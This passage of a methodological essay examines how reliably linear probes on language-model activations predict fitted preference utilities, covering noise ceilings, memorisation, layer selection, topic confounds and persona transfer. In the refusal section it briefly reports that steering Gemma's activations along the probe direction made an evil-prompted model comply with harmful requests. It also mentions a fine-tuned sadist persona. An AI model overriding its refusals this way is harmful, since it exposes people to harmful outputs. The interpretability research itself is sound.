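The labels' reliability therefore depends on which sources of variation count as error. If only variation across seeds counts, the reliability is 0.94 and the ceiling is 0.97. If wording also counts, the reliability is 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.87. Counting order as well lowers them to 0.72 and 0.85. Wording might matter much less in practice, since in Jee and Shaw's film comparisons, replacing "prefer" with a near-synonym changed the ranking little more than a rerun did.

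The same numbers show how best to spend additional queries. If researchers average the utilities over $n_w$ wordings, $n_o$ orders and $n_s$ seeds for each combination, the reliability becomes

$$R = \frac{0.72}{0.72 + \dfrac{0.17}{n_w} + \dfrac{0.03}{n_o} + \dfrac{0.02}{n_w n_o} + \dfrac{0.06}{n_w n_o n_s}}$$

| Runs averaged | Reliability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Four seeds, with one wording and one order | 0.75 | 0.87 |
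| Two wordings, each in both orders | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Four wordings, with one order | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The last three rows cost the same, but repeating one prompt with new seeds gains very little.

The result depends on which wordings researchers include. Kishore warns that near-identical paraphrases hide error, while versions that change the meaning add extraneous error, and recommends six to ten wordings that experts have checked. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) samples from a much broader set, treating a basic prompt, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitates looking up documents as samples of commonly used strategies. For preferences, reasoning may change the choice itself, so a low correlation between such prompts would not necessarily mean the labels are noisy.

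### When the lower ceiling applies

Li and Ni offer a rule for deciding what counts as error. If the reported result specifies a setting, as in "accuracy with two examples in the prompt", that setting is part of what is being measured. If the result doesn't specify it, and any other setting would have been equally acceptable, differences between settings are noise. So reliability across seeds is the right measure for a claim about how Gemma chooses under the template "Choose one and complete it", but wording should count as error for a claim about what Gemma prefers however the question is worded.

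A probe can score above the lower ceiling when its training and test labels use the same wording, because the wording affects both sets of labels and the probe may learn to predict those effects from the activations. In the invented example, such a probe could score up to 0.97. Dividing an observed score of 0.86 by the lower ceiling of 0.87 would then be a mistake. The result, 0.99, would make the probe look almost perfect, even though part of its score might come from predicting the effects of the wording.

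The lower ceiling applies when the test labels come from a new wording whose effects are unrelated to the probe's predictions. The next table extends the invented example to two ideal probes and keeps the option order fixed.

| What the probe predicts perfectly | Score with the first wording | Score with a new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities under the first wording, without random error | 0.97 | 0.77 |
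| Utilities averaged over all wordings | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The first probe scores $0.75/\sqrt{0.94}$ on the new wording, which is lower than the second probe's score because the first probe also predicts shifts that occur only under the first wording. Researchers who want a probe to work across wordings should therefore train it on labels averaged over several wordings, even though this can lower its score on any one of those wordings.

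### A separate ceiling on pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy has a different ceiling, because the test compares the probe with the model's choices, and those are partly random. Suppose the model chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $p$. A predictor that knew $p$ exactly would always name the more likely option, and a single sampled answer would agree with it with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. The ceiling is the average of this over the $n$ tested pairs:

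$$\text{highest accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \max(p, 1-p)$$

With the noise term set to 1, the ceiling for pairs with a given utility gap is:

| Utility gap | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 98% |

If half of the tested pairs had a gap of 0.5 and the other half a gap of 1, a perfect probe would score 77%. Gilg's probe for Gemma also scored 77%, but that figure alone doesn't show how close the probe was to perfect. If the pairs it was tested on had much larger gaps, 77% would be a poor result.

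Testing against the majority of several answers would raise this ceiling, but more comparisons per task would not, because the ceiling depends on the randomness of the choices and not on errors in the fitted utilities. With a gap of 0.5, the majority of 11 independent answers favours the better option 91% of the time, compared with 69% for a single answer. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o's utilities against majorities, which is one reason why the 92.0% they report is not comparable with Gilg's 77%.

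Researchers don't know the true choice probabilities, so they estimate the cap by checking how often the fitted utilities predict the choices on the same pairs. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* gives a cap of about 87% for Gemma in a footnote. The probe's accuracy was 77%, which is 27 of the 37 percentage points between chance (50%) and the cap.

The 87% may be too high a cap if it comes from the same choices that Gilg used to fit the utilities. Fitting shifts the utilities of the two tasks in each choice towards agreeing with that choice. Suppose every choice were a coin flip and each task were compared once with each of 15 randomly chosen others. The fitted utilities would still match roughly 65% of the choices used to fit them, though no predictor could do better than 50% on new ones.

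Testing the utilities on held-out choices underestimates the ceiling, because errors in the utilities lower their accuracy. The true ceiling should therefore lie between the two figures. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a paper on comparing computational models with brain activity, likewise places its noise ceiling between an upper estimate from data used in the fit and a lower one from held-out data. A probe could exceed the held-out accuracy of the fitted utilities, because it learns from thousands of tasks and can average out some of the errors in individual labels.

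A rough calculation can also check whether the probe's accuracy and correlation agree. Suppose that the error-free utilities and the probe's predictions follow a joint normal distribution, the utilities have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the researchers test random pairs. The expected accuracy is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\left(r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

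If $\sigma$ is 1.6, a perfect predictor is 87% accurate, the same as Gilg's cap. Utilities from another run with a reliability of 0.94 would then predict 85% of new choices correctly, and a probe with a true correlation of 0.89 would predict 80%.

The reported 77% is only slightly lower. The difference could arise because the program that chose Gilg's pairs favoured closer pairs than random sampling would produce. The probe's accuracy of 77% and its correlation of 0.86 are therefore roughly consistent, even though the accuracy looks much less impressive. Reporting the held-out accuracy of the fitted utilities next to the probe's accuracy on the same pairs would allow the comparison without assuming a normal distribution.

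## How a probe's score can be too high

Random error lowers a probe's score, but other problems can make it too high. The test may reuse information from training, or the probe may predict utilities from something other than preference, such as a task's topic.

### Testing on familiar items

Mazeika and colleagues test their probes on pairs of outcomes that they kept out of training, but they don't describe holding out any individual outcomes. The probe may have trained on both outcomes in a test pair, such as the kayak and the horse, as parts of other pairs. There are only 500 outcomes, and each layer of Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 activations per token, so a weighted sum of the activations can generally assign any set of values to the outcomes. The probe could therefore reproduce the freely fitted utilities one by one and predict the held-out pairs as well as those utilities do, even if the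 activations were random numbers that only identified each outcome.

The real probes' test error fell with depth, which is some evidence that they did more than memorise, because memorising alone should work about equally well at most layers. The near-chance result for the smallest Llama model is harder to interpret. Memorising was possible there too, because the model has more activations than there are outcomes, but smaller models' choices fit a utility scale less well, which limits any probe.

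A control task would measure how much memorising contributes. Hewitt and Liang introduced the idea in 2019 for probes that assign grammatical labels to words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and tested how well a probe could learn those labels. Because the labels were random, a probe could succeed only by memorising words that came up again in the test. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones shows how much of its accuracy comes from the activations' structure.

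Researchers could give each of the 500 outcomes a random utility, simulate choices from those utilities, and train a probe on the simulated choices. If the probe predicted held-out simulated choices nearly as well as real ones, its score on real choices would be poor evidence of a utility representation. The simulated coin-flip chooser that Mazeika and colleagues used for their utility fits wouldn't work here, because coin flips give the probe no consistent utilities to memorise.

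Holding out whole outcomes avoids the problem. If the researchers set aside 100 of the 500 outcomes at random for testing, about 5,700 of the 8,965 sampled pairs would contain only training outcomes and about 360 only test outcomes. They would have to exclude the remaining pairs, which contain one outcome of each kind, from both sets.

Gilg and colleagues tested their probes on tasks that were not used in training. On 1,000 such tasks, a probe trained on shuffled labels would have a correlation of about zero, give or take 0.03, so a shuffled-label control would mainly catch mistakes in the code.

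Memorising is easiest when there are few items. In *SCoUT*, a 2026 study of stereotypes, Wu, Li and Xue asked language models which of two social groups was warmer or more competent, and fitted Thurstonian scores for 98 groups. They then trained a ridge probe on every attention head, a component within a layer that moves information between tokens. Probes on the best heads reached rank correlations of 0.83 for warmth and 0.90 for competence. They describe no held-out groups for these probes, and each head in their main model, Llama 3.3 70B, outputs 128 numbers, which is more than the number of groups.

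Ridge regression reduces overfitting less than one might expect. If the 128 numbers were independent, a probe's predictions for the 98 groups it was trained on would correlate at about 0.75 with random scores even under a very heavy penalty, and a lighter penalty would bring the correlation closer to 1. Real activations vary together, which lowers these figures. A test on single words provides better evidence. Although the probes had trained only on groups, they gave higher scores, on average, to words that people rate as warm or competent than to words rated low on those traits.

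*Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies* (Sainath, 2026) fitted utilities to 15 demographic groups and found a linear direction that predicts their whole ranking from neutral sentences. In a space with thousands of dimensions, some direction will put 15 distinct groups in almost any order. Testing the probe on new sentences about the same 15 groups would not be much harder, because it would only have to identify the group each sentence mentions.

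### Errors that training and test labels share

Even if a study keeps its training and test tasks separate, fitting all the utilities together can link their errors, because errors spread between items that were compared with each other or with the same other items. For example, if a recipe in the training set beats a limerick in the test set by chance, the joint fit raises the recipe's utility and lowers the limerick's.

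These links raise the probe's score only if a test task's error resembles the errors of training tasks with similar activations. That should rarely happen for individual tasks with randomly drawn rivals. It is more likely when an error shifts a whole group of tasks. For example, if only a few comparisons connect the maths problems to the other tasks, chance results in those comparisons can raise the fitted utilities of all the maths problems. The probe can then learn from the training labels to overvalue maths, and this will raise its score because the test labels contain the same error.

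Suppose the true utilities have a variance of 1, the random shift for each group has a variance of 0.09, and the further error for each task has a variance of 0.06. A probe that learned the true utilities and the group shifts perfectly would score 0.97 on test labels from the same fit, but 0.89 on labels from an independent run with new group shifts.

A shift of 0.3 occurs only when very few comparisons link the groups. With 10,000 comparisons between maths problems and other tasks of similar utility, the typical shift would be a negligible 0.01 or so. Shared errors should matter most in small studies, in studies with few comparisons between groups, and in studies that add pseudolabels, which copy an item's current error into many predicted results.

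Gilg and colleagues avoided the problem by taking their test utilities from an independent run.

### Reporting the best layer

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer to probe, so they try several. If they report the highest test score, luck helps to decide which layer they report. With $m$ equally good layers and independent errors, the best score exceeds the true one by roughly

$$c_m \times \text{standard error}$$

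where $c_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.5 for ten layers and 2.4 for 80.

Mazeika and colleagues report the test accuracy of whichever layer scored highest. If they tested on 1,000 pairs and the true accuracy was 85%, the standard error would be 1.1 percentage points, and picking the best of 80 independent layers would add 2.7 points. The real gain must be smaller, because all layers are tested on the same pairs and neighbouring layers have similar activations. This gain can't explain why the probe scores near chance on a small model but nearly matches the freely fitted utilities on a large one.

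Gilg and colleagues chose the layer and token for each model on held-out tasks, but they don't state whether these were separate from the final test tasks. Even if the tasks were the same, this choice could have inflated the score only slightly. Gemma's scores vary little from layer 26 to layer 35, and scores at the three token positions at the end of the user's turn differ by less than 0.01. In a sweep of 20 layers, the highest correlation was 0.835, at layer 29 and the token after end-of-turn. For their main results, they instead used the probe at layer 32 and the end-of-turn token, which reached 0.825 in that sweep.

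They also probed versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to have different characters. For these, they plot the score at a fixed layer next to the best score from five layers, so readers can see how much choosing the best layer raises the score.

Choosing the best-scoring layer or head can inflate the score more when there are thousands of candidates. Llama 3.3 70B has 5,120 attention heads. With 98 groups, the best of 5,120 independent and useless heads would reach a correlation of about 0.36 by luck, even if every prediction were for a held-out group. Wu and colleagues report much higher correlations of 0.83 and 0.90, so selection alone can't explain their result, but it adds to any inflation from memorisation. Researchers can generally avoid this selection bias by choosing the layer or head on validation items and reporting its score on a third set.

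### Systematic errors that look like preferences

A new run with new tasks removes shared random error but not systematic error, and a probe can learn any systematic error that depends on the items' content.

Suppose the variance in the labels has three unrelated sources, with 70% from the preference researchers want to measure, 24% from a systematic error that the activations encode, and 6% from random error. The reliability across runs is then 0.94. The table compares two ideal probes.

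| What the probe predicts perfectly | Reported score | Score after correction for random error | Correlation with the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference plus systematic error | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Preference only | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The correction makes the first probe look perfect and the second look flawed, when the second is the one that researchers want.

Using a lower reliability doesn't help. If the researchers estimated it from runs with different prompts, in which the systematic error did not recur, they would get 0.70. The first probe's corrected score would then be $0.97/\sqrt{0.70}$, or 1.16, which is impossible for a correlation. Apart from sampling error, a corrected score above 1 means that the reliability was too low for the test, though the reliability can also be wrong when the corrected score is below 1.

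Refusals could produce this kind of error. In Gilg's earlier write-up, GPT-OSS-120B refused about 35% of harmful requests, 34% of requests on security and legal topics, and 26% of attempts to manipulate the model. Gilg suspected that refusals made the utilities noisier, because the probe did better on safety topics when they were left out of training. But refusals depend on what a task asks for, so part of the error may recur across runs. For instance, if the software counted every refusal as a loss, harmful tasks would get utilities that were too low in every run, and a probe could raise its score just by detecting harm.

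Researchers could look for such errors by testing the probe on labels from another prompt and by comparing its accuracy on tasks with high and low refusal rates.

### How much a topic can explain

A probe can also score well by recognising topics, without any error in the labels. Suppose 60% of the variance in the utilities lies between topics and 40% lies within them. A predictor that gave every task its topic's average utility would explain 60% of the variance, so its correlation with the labels would be

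$$r = \sqrt{0.60} \approx 0.77$$

A probe could correctly predict that the model prefers maths problems to harmful requests, but be unable to predict which of two maths problems the model prefers.

More generally, let $B$ be the share of variance between topics, and let $r_w$ be the probe's correlation with the labels within topics. If the probe gets the topic averages right and scales its other predictions correctly, then

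$$r^2 = B + (1-B)\,r_w^2$$

With $B = 0.60$, Gemma's overall score of 0.867 would imply a correlation of 0.62 within topics, and Qwen's 0.943 would imply 0.85. Random error also makes up a larger share of the variance within topics. If it accounts for 6% of the total variance, it accounts for 15% of the variance within topics, so the highest correlation a probe could reach is 0.92 within topics, compared with 0.97 overall.

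The usual check is to leave out one topic at a time. Gilg and colleagues used a language model to sort the tasks into 14 topics. For each topic, they trained a probe on the other 13 and used it to predict the utilities of the tasks in that topic. They then pooled the predictions and correlated them with the fitted utilities.

| Model | Score on familiar topics | Score on left-out topics | Change in variance explained |
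|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 | 75% to 70% |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 | 89% to 76% |

Neither probe can be relying mainly on each topic's average utility, because neither was trained on the topic it was predicting. Qwen's lead over Gemma is half as large on new topics, so part of its advantage on familiar topics came from information that doesn't carry over.

This check has limits because topics overlap. Harmful requests resemble security questions, and maths resembles coding, so training on the other 13 topics may teach the probe a lot about the one left out. The topic labels are also imperfect. Two language models agreed on the main topic of 88.2% of the 2,822 tasks they had sorted into shared categories, so the training set probably contains some tasks that belong to the left-out topic. Tasks from different topics can also share features, such as their length or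 whether they have a definite answer.

Pooling the predictions also lets differences between topics raise the score. In the example, a probe that correctly predicted each left-out topic's average from such general features, but ranked the tasks within each topic at random, would still score 0.77. Computing a separate correlation within each left-out topic would show whether the probe can rank similar tasks.

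Researchers could also shuffle the training utilities only among tasks with the same topic. This would preserve each topic's average but make the differences within topics meaningless. A probe trained on the shuffled utilities would then show how high a score topics alone can produce.

### What other models' descriptions can predict

Even a probe that scores high within topics could be relying on descriptive features. To estimate how well these features alone predict Gemma's utilities, researchers train the same kind of probe on vectors from a text encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers summarising its meaning. The encoder has no access to Gemma's activations, so a probe trained on its vectors can only use information from the text.

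In Gilg's earlier write-up, a small encoder reached a correlation of 0.35 on left-out topics, compared with 0.82 for Gemma's own activations. A reader objected that comparing an encoder with 22 million parameters to a model with 27 billion was unfair, and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has about 8 billion. Gilg tried it and reported that it almost matched another baseline, the pre-trained version of Gemma, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

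| Source of the vectors | Correlation on left-out topics | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, assistant version | 0.82 | 67% |
| Gemma-3-27B, pre-trained version | 0.63 | 40% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | slightly below 0.63 | just under 40% |
| Small text encoder (22 million parameters) | 0.35 | 12% |

A better encoder roughly tripled the share of variance that text alone could explain. The 0.35 was low mostly because the first encoder was weak, and an even better one might explain more than 40% of the variance.

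Gilg and colleagues adopted the larger encoder for their later paper. The probes for both Gemma and Qwen beat it, by a wider margin on left-out topics than on familiar ones, so they must use some information that is less available from the encoder. That information need not be preference, because a large chat model may simply describe tasks in more detail. The encoder is also not purely descriptive, since its probe learned from the same utilities and separated harmful from benign requests better than Gemma's probe did at the end of the user's message.

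The pre-trained model is in some ways a better comparison, since it has the same size and architecture as the assistant. The gap between 0.63 and 0.82 is largest for safety topics, maths and coding, where developers concentrate their later training. The extra information may well therefore concern the assistant's preferences. But later training may also teach the model to gather information about the task at the token where the user's turn ends. Gilg read the assistant's activations at that token and the pre-trained model's at the last token of the prompt, and acknowledged in the comments that choosing a different token might not rule out this explanation.

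The 0.63 is also an imperfect measure of description, because a pre-trained model may already represent what various characters would like, as Gilg suggests. Sainath found the ranking of demographic groups in pre-trained models too, and further training made it several times stronger. If the same holds for tasks, subtracting the pre-trained score would also remove some information about preferences.

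The reader also proposed a cross-test with two chat models. Researchers would use each model's activations to predict both its own utilities and the other model's. If each model's activations predicted its own utilities best, a richer description of the tasks could not be the whole explanation. Gilg agreed that this would be informative but noted that the models' preferences would need to differ enough.

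### Changing the preference while keeping the task

Another way to test whether a probe tracks the model's preferences or only fixed properties of the task is to keep the task the same and change what the model prefers. A probe that tracks only those properties should then fail to predict the new preferences.

Gilg's earlier write-up tested this with the prompts that gave Gemma a preference for or against subjects such as cheese. For tasks about the subject in the prompt, the change in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often Gemma chose the task. Across all tasks, including unrelated ones, the correlation was 0.65.

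The utilities refitted under these prompts provide a stricter test. A probe that always predicted the default utilities perfectly would score only 0.11 on the refitted ones. The actual probe, trained only on the default utilities, scored 0.63 when given activations recorded under the new prompts. Topic averages learned from the default utilities can't explain that result.

But the activations also reflect the prompt, and "you adore cheese" describes what the model is supposed to like. A probe might respond to a match between the subjects of the prompt and the task. Gilg and colleagues tested for this with ten-sentence biographies that differed in one sentence. In one version the character was fascinated by TED talks on AI, and in another the character found them painfully dull. Both versions mention the subject, so a match would raise the score of a task about it equally in each. In 36 of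 40 such comparisons on Gemma, and 26 of 28 on Qwen, the task about that subject showed the largest difference in probe score out of 50 tasks.

This rules out simple word overlap, but not a feature that combines the subject with the attitude expressed towards it. Gilg and colleagues compared Gemma's probe with the text encoder to test whether a good description of the whole conversation would be enough. They paired 500 harmful requests with benign versions, added a reply that carried out each request, and subtracted the average score of the benign versions from that of the harmful ones.

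| Prompt | Gemma's probe | Text-encoder probe |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil character | +1.15 | −1.01 |

Under the evil prompt, Gemma's probe scored the harmful versions higher, while the encoder's probe still scored them lower, so the encoder's description of the conversation was not enough to reproduce the reversal in Gemma's probe.

However, the reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when the probe read the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at both positions, the difference shrank towards zero without changing sign. The encoder's probe can also reverse under other prompts, as its scores for true and false statements did when the prompt included an instruction to lie. A reversal is therefore evidence against pure description only when a strong encoder's probe does not reverse on the same texts.

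### Removing the probe's direction

The checks so far test one probe at a time. Gilg and colleagues also tested whether other weighted sums of the same activations could do as well. After training a probe with weights $w$ on Gemma, they removed its direction from every activation vector:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

The old probe gives the same prediction for every $h'$, because $w \cdot h'$ is always zero. They then trained a new probe on the altered activations, removed that probe's direction too, and repeated the process.

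Removing directions barely lowered accuracy on new tasks from familiar topics, because other directions contained much of the same information. On left-out topics, accuracy collapsed after the first direction was removed. The score for left-out topics was the average of the correlations within each topic, rather than one correlation across pooled predictions, so correct guesses about topic averages could not keep it high.

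The first probe and the later ones scored almost the same on familiar topics, but only the first worked on new topics. This is the clearest evidence that a score on familiar topics can overstate how well a probe generalizes. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the later probes' directions encode topic-specific features.

Their test with changed prompts complicates this conclusion. They applied the first three directions to activations recorded under 20 persona prompts and compared the scores with the utilities fitted under each prompt. The second direction, which had failed on new topics, did almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. The third averaged about 0.50 for characters with positive tastes but only 0.16 for prompts that explicitly reversed the default preferences.

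A direction that encoded only fixed facts about particular topics should not follow changes in preference so well, so the second direction may contain real information about preferences that works only for the topics it was trained on. A probe that passes the prompt test may therefore still fail on new topics, and such a failure doesn't show that the probe reads only description.

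## Comparing probe scores across topics, personas and models

A probe's score is its true correlation multiplied by the square root of the labels' reliability, so unequal reliability can distort any comparison of two scores. Suppose a probe has a true correlation of 0.9 with the utilities of both maths problems and harmful requests. If the labels have a reliability of 0.95 for maths and 0.70 for harmful requests, the probe scores 0.88 and 0.75. Unequal reliability can also hide a real difference. With the same reliabilities, true correlations of 0.80 for maths and 0.93 for harmful requests would both give scores of about 0.78.

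When two probes predict the same utilities, random error in those utilities lowers both scores by the same proportion, so the ratio between the scores doesn't change. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the probe on the assistant version of Gemma-3-27B scored 0.82 on held-out topics and the probe on the pre-trained version scored 0.63. Both were predicting the same utilities, so the ratio stays at 1.3 however noisy the utilities are. The difference between the scores does shrink as the noise increases. Gilg found some of the largest differences on safety topics, so if those topics have the noisiest utilities, the noise made the differences look smaller than they are.

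### How refusals get into the labels

Scores on different topics are harder to compare. GPT-OSS-120B refused 26% to 35% of requests on three safety topics. Its probe did poorly on such topics, but did better when Gilg left them out of the training data. Gilg suspected that refusals had disturbed the fitted utilities.

A refusal isn't a choice, so researchers need a rule for scoring it. The Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika works, publishes a dashboard of AI values that drops refusals from the data. The utility fits in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* instead count each unparseable reply as half a vote for each option. A third possibility is to count the refusal as a loss for the harmful task. Suppose a model compares a harmful request with a recipe 20 times, picks the recipe 12 times and the harmful request once, and refuses seven times. With the noise term set to 1, the rules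 give these results:

| Treatment of the seven refusals | Harmful request's share | Recipe's lead in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1 of 13 | 1.43 |
| Half a vote for each task | 4.5 of 20 | 0.76 |
| Loss for the harmful request | 1 of 20 | 1.64 |

A side effect of the half-vote rule is that a refusal can improve a task's position. A task that loses all 15 of its comparisons has no finite utility, but if it loses 14 and the model refuses once, it gets half a win and a utility of −1.83, assuming the competing tasks all have utilities of zero.

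Gilg's template asks the model to name a task and then complete it. If the model names the harmful task and then refuses to do it, software that reads only the first words would still record a win for that task. This may matter for personas, because in a separate open-ended test, Gemma complied with none of the harmful requests under the evil persona's prompt unless Gilg and colleagues pushed its activations along the probe's direction.

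Dropping refusals leaves fewer comparisons, but this alone would lower reliability only slightly. If 15 comparisons per task give a reliability of 0.94, losing 35% of them at random lowers it to 0.91. But the losses are probably not random. Active learning tends to pair tasks with similar utilities, so it often pairs harmful requests with each other, and the model is likely to refuse when both options are harmful. The fit then has the least information about how harmful requests rank against each other. Having fewer comparisons also leaves more tasks with no wins. For a task whose utility is 1.5 below that of each rival, the chance of winning none rises from 35% with 15 comparisons to 50% with 10.

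These extreme utilities could explain why the probe did better when trained without the safety topics. Ridge regression penalizes squared errors, so a few hundred harmful requests with extremely low utilities could shift the probe's weights a lot. Errors in the test labels can't explain the result if Gilg used the same test labels both times, because they would have lowered both scores equally. Ordinary noise in the training labels is not a very convincing explanation either, since noisy labels still contain some information and their errors partly cancel over many tasks. The result is also some evidence against a large, predictable error that recurs in every run, because a probe trained on the safety topics would have learned to predict that error.

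Gilg could test this by training the probe without the safety topics, with them, and with their utilities refitted under a different rule for refusals, then scoring all three versions on the same test labels. If the third probe did much better than the second, the treatment of refusals would be a large part of the problem.

### Topics with a narrow range of utilities

Probes could score poorly on safety topics even with clean labels. Gemma strongly avoids harmful requests, so the utilities of these requests may all lie near the bottom of the scale, and a narrower range of utilities lowers the correlation.

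The earlier estimates for Gemma divide the variance in the labels into 74% that the probe predicts, 20% that is consistent across runs but that the probe misses, and 6% random error. Suppose that within one topic the predicted part shrinks from 0.74 to 0.16, while the other two parts stay at 0.20 and 0.06. The probe's score within that topic is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{0.16+0.20+0.06}} \approx 0.62$$

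The next table compares this effect with that of doubling the random error.

| Tasks tested | Reliability of the labels | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Whole pool, with twice the random error | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| One topic with a narrow range | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| The same topic, with twice the random error | 0.75 | 0.58 |

In this example, the narrow range lowers the probe's score within the topic far more than the extra noise does. The probe's predictions are no less accurate there, since their typical error is 0.51 in both the first and third rows. Correcting for reliability doesn't remove the drop, because it raises the score only from 0.62 to 0.67, compared with 0.89 for the whole pool.

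To compare topics, researchers therefore need the probe's typical error and the spread of the utilities as well as the probe's correlation. They also need a separate reliability for each topic, which they can get by correlating two runs within that topic. The reliability of 0.94 for Gemma's whole pool could hide a much lower value among the harmful requests.

### A baseline with twice the error

The same problem affects comparisons between personas. Gilg and colleagues fitted separate utilities for the default Assistant and six prompted personas: an evil character, a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. They trained a probe on each persona and applied it to activations recorded under the others' prompts. Their baseline was the correlation between the two personas' fitted utilities, which is meant to be the score of a probe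 that only reproduces the preferences it was trained on. All 42 combinations of training and test persona scored above this baseline.

The baseline is slightly too easy to beat, because it contains random error from two sets of labels and a probe's score contains error from only one. If personas A and B have a true correlation of $\rho$ and labels with reliabilities $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$r(\text{utilities of A and B}) = \rho\sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

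A probe that reproduced A's error-free utilities perfectly, and ignored B's prompt entirely, would score

$$r(\text{copying probe}) = \rho\sqrt{R_B}$$

If the true correlation is 0.5 and both reliabilities are 0.6, the two personas' fitted utilities correlate at 0.30, but the copying probe scores 0.39. The higher score makes the probe seem to have learned something about persona B, although it has not. With reliabilities of 0.94, the figures are 0.47 and 0.485, a difference of less than 0.02.

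A real probe doesn't reproduce A's utilities perfectly. If its true correlation with them is 0.89 and its mistakes are unrelated to B's preferences, its score in the last example falls to 0.43, which is below the baseline. So the baseline may well be too strict for Gemma. A fairer baseline would apply A's probe to activations recorded under A's own prompt and correlate those predictions with B's utilities. The predictions would then have the same kind of imperfections as in the real test, and the only label error in either score would come from B's labels.

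This asymmetry can't explain the result for the evil persona. Its utilities correlate with the Assistant's at −0.146, yet the Assistant's probe predicts them at +0.243. Random error moves a correlation towards zero but doesn't change its sign. A probe that perfectly reproduced the Assistant's preferences would score −0.151 if the Assistant's labels had a reliability of 0.94, and −0.188 if they had a reliability of 0.6, so lower reliability would put the expected score further from the observed one. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the standard error of a correlation over 1,000 test tasks is about 0.03. The evil prompt must change something in the activations that affects the probe's scores, although a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only 6% of the variance in the evil persona's labels.

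### Which persona comparisons are safe

Of the seven personas' probes, the contrarian's is the least accurate on its own persona but transfers best to the others at all five layers that Gilg and colleagues tested. The slacker's probe is the most accurate on its own persona and transfers worst. Label error might explain part of this. The contrarian is prompted to avoid whatever most people would choose, so a task's appeal depends on the task it is paired with, and a single utility scale may fit such choices badly. Noise in the test labels would limit the probe's score on the contrarian's own utilities, while noise in the training labels would partly average out and harm transfer less. The slacker prefers quick tasks, and a probe could predict that preference well from a task's length and difficulty, which are of little use for predicting the mathematician's preferences.

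Comparing several probes on one target persona is safe in the same way as comparing two models' activations on one set of utilities. Comparing one probe's scores across several target personas is less safe. The transfer score from persona A to persona B often differs from the score from B to A. The median difference is 0.19 and the average score is about 0.44, which would correspond to a pair of scores of 0.535 and 0.345. If unequal reliability were the only cause of that difference, one persona's labels would have to be 2.4 times as reliable as the other's, for example 0.94 against 0.39. That seems too large to be typical, so most of the asymmetry probably has other causes.

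Gilg and colleagues also tested whether a probe's predictions are biased towards the persona it was trained on. For the 30 combinations that exclude the Assistant, predictions for a new persona correlated at 0.674 with the training persona's utilities and at only 0.43 with the new persona's own. The first correlation was still 0.672 after they controlled for the new persona's utilities. They argue that this rules out a probe that only predicts which tasks are good in general, because the control would have removed any such shared component.

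That argument is weaker than it looks, because removing the new persona's utilities takes out only part of any component the personas share. Those utilities also contain the new persona's own tastes and random error. A probe that predicted only general appeal, with raw correlations of 0.674 and 0.43, would still have a correlation of about 0.64 after the removal. The raw correlations are better evidence. Each of the six personas is the training persona as often as it is the new one, so a score for general appeal should correlate equally with both on average, and differences in label reliability should also balance out.

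### The same character in two versions

The result for the evil persona was different in Gilg's earlier write-up, where the default probe scored −0.16 on a sadist named Damien Kross. The evil persona in the later paper appears to be the same character, since it has the same name and its prompt shares several phrases with the abbreviated one in the write-up. The later paper also reports a similar figure, −0.146, but that is a correlation between utilities, not a probe score.

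Several things changed between the versions:

| | Earlier write-up | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks used to train the default probe | 10,000 | about 4,000 |
| Tasks measured per persona | 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Layer | 31 | 32 |
| Token | Start of the model's turn | End of the user's turn |
| Location of the persona's instructions | System prompt | User message, before the task |
| Default probe's score on Damien Kross | −0.16 | +0.243 |

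The location may differ only in how it is described, because Gemma has no separate system role. The wording of the prompt could also have changed. None of these differences is an obvious cause, and the two results aren't enough to identify one. Testing the old probe on the new utilities and the new probe on the old ones, each with activations from its own layer and token, would at least show whether the probe or the labels made the difference.

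Noise in the sadist's labels was not the main reason for the earlier failure. A probe trained on another character, a villain, reached 0.68 on the same sadist, so the reliability of the sadist's labels must have been at least about 0.46. Correcting the default probe's score for that much noise would change it from −0.16 to −0.24. In the comments, Gilg wrote that probes in the write-up consistently transferred better than the utility correlations would predict. If that includes the sadist, the correlation between its utilities and the default ones must have been below −0.16, and the results in the two versions differ less than their opposite signs suggest.

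### Characters trained into the weights

Gilg and colleagues created the Qwen sadist persona by fine-tuning on 1,485 examples. Its probe scored 0.71, compared with about 0.94 for the ordinary Assistant. They attributed the lower score partly to a smaller test set and partly to refusals.

A smaller test set makes a score less certain, but doesn't lower it on average. Refusals could lower it, but Gilg and colleagues report a refusal rate of only 4% for the fine-tuned model. If those refusals were spread evenly and dropped, a reliability of 0.94 would hardly change. Label error could explain the whole drop only if reliability were about 0.54, and for that, refusals would have to be much more common during the utility measurement or reduce reliability much more than so few normally would. The probe may also predict the sadist's preferences less well. A second run of the sadist's comparisons would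 show how much of the drop comes from the labels.

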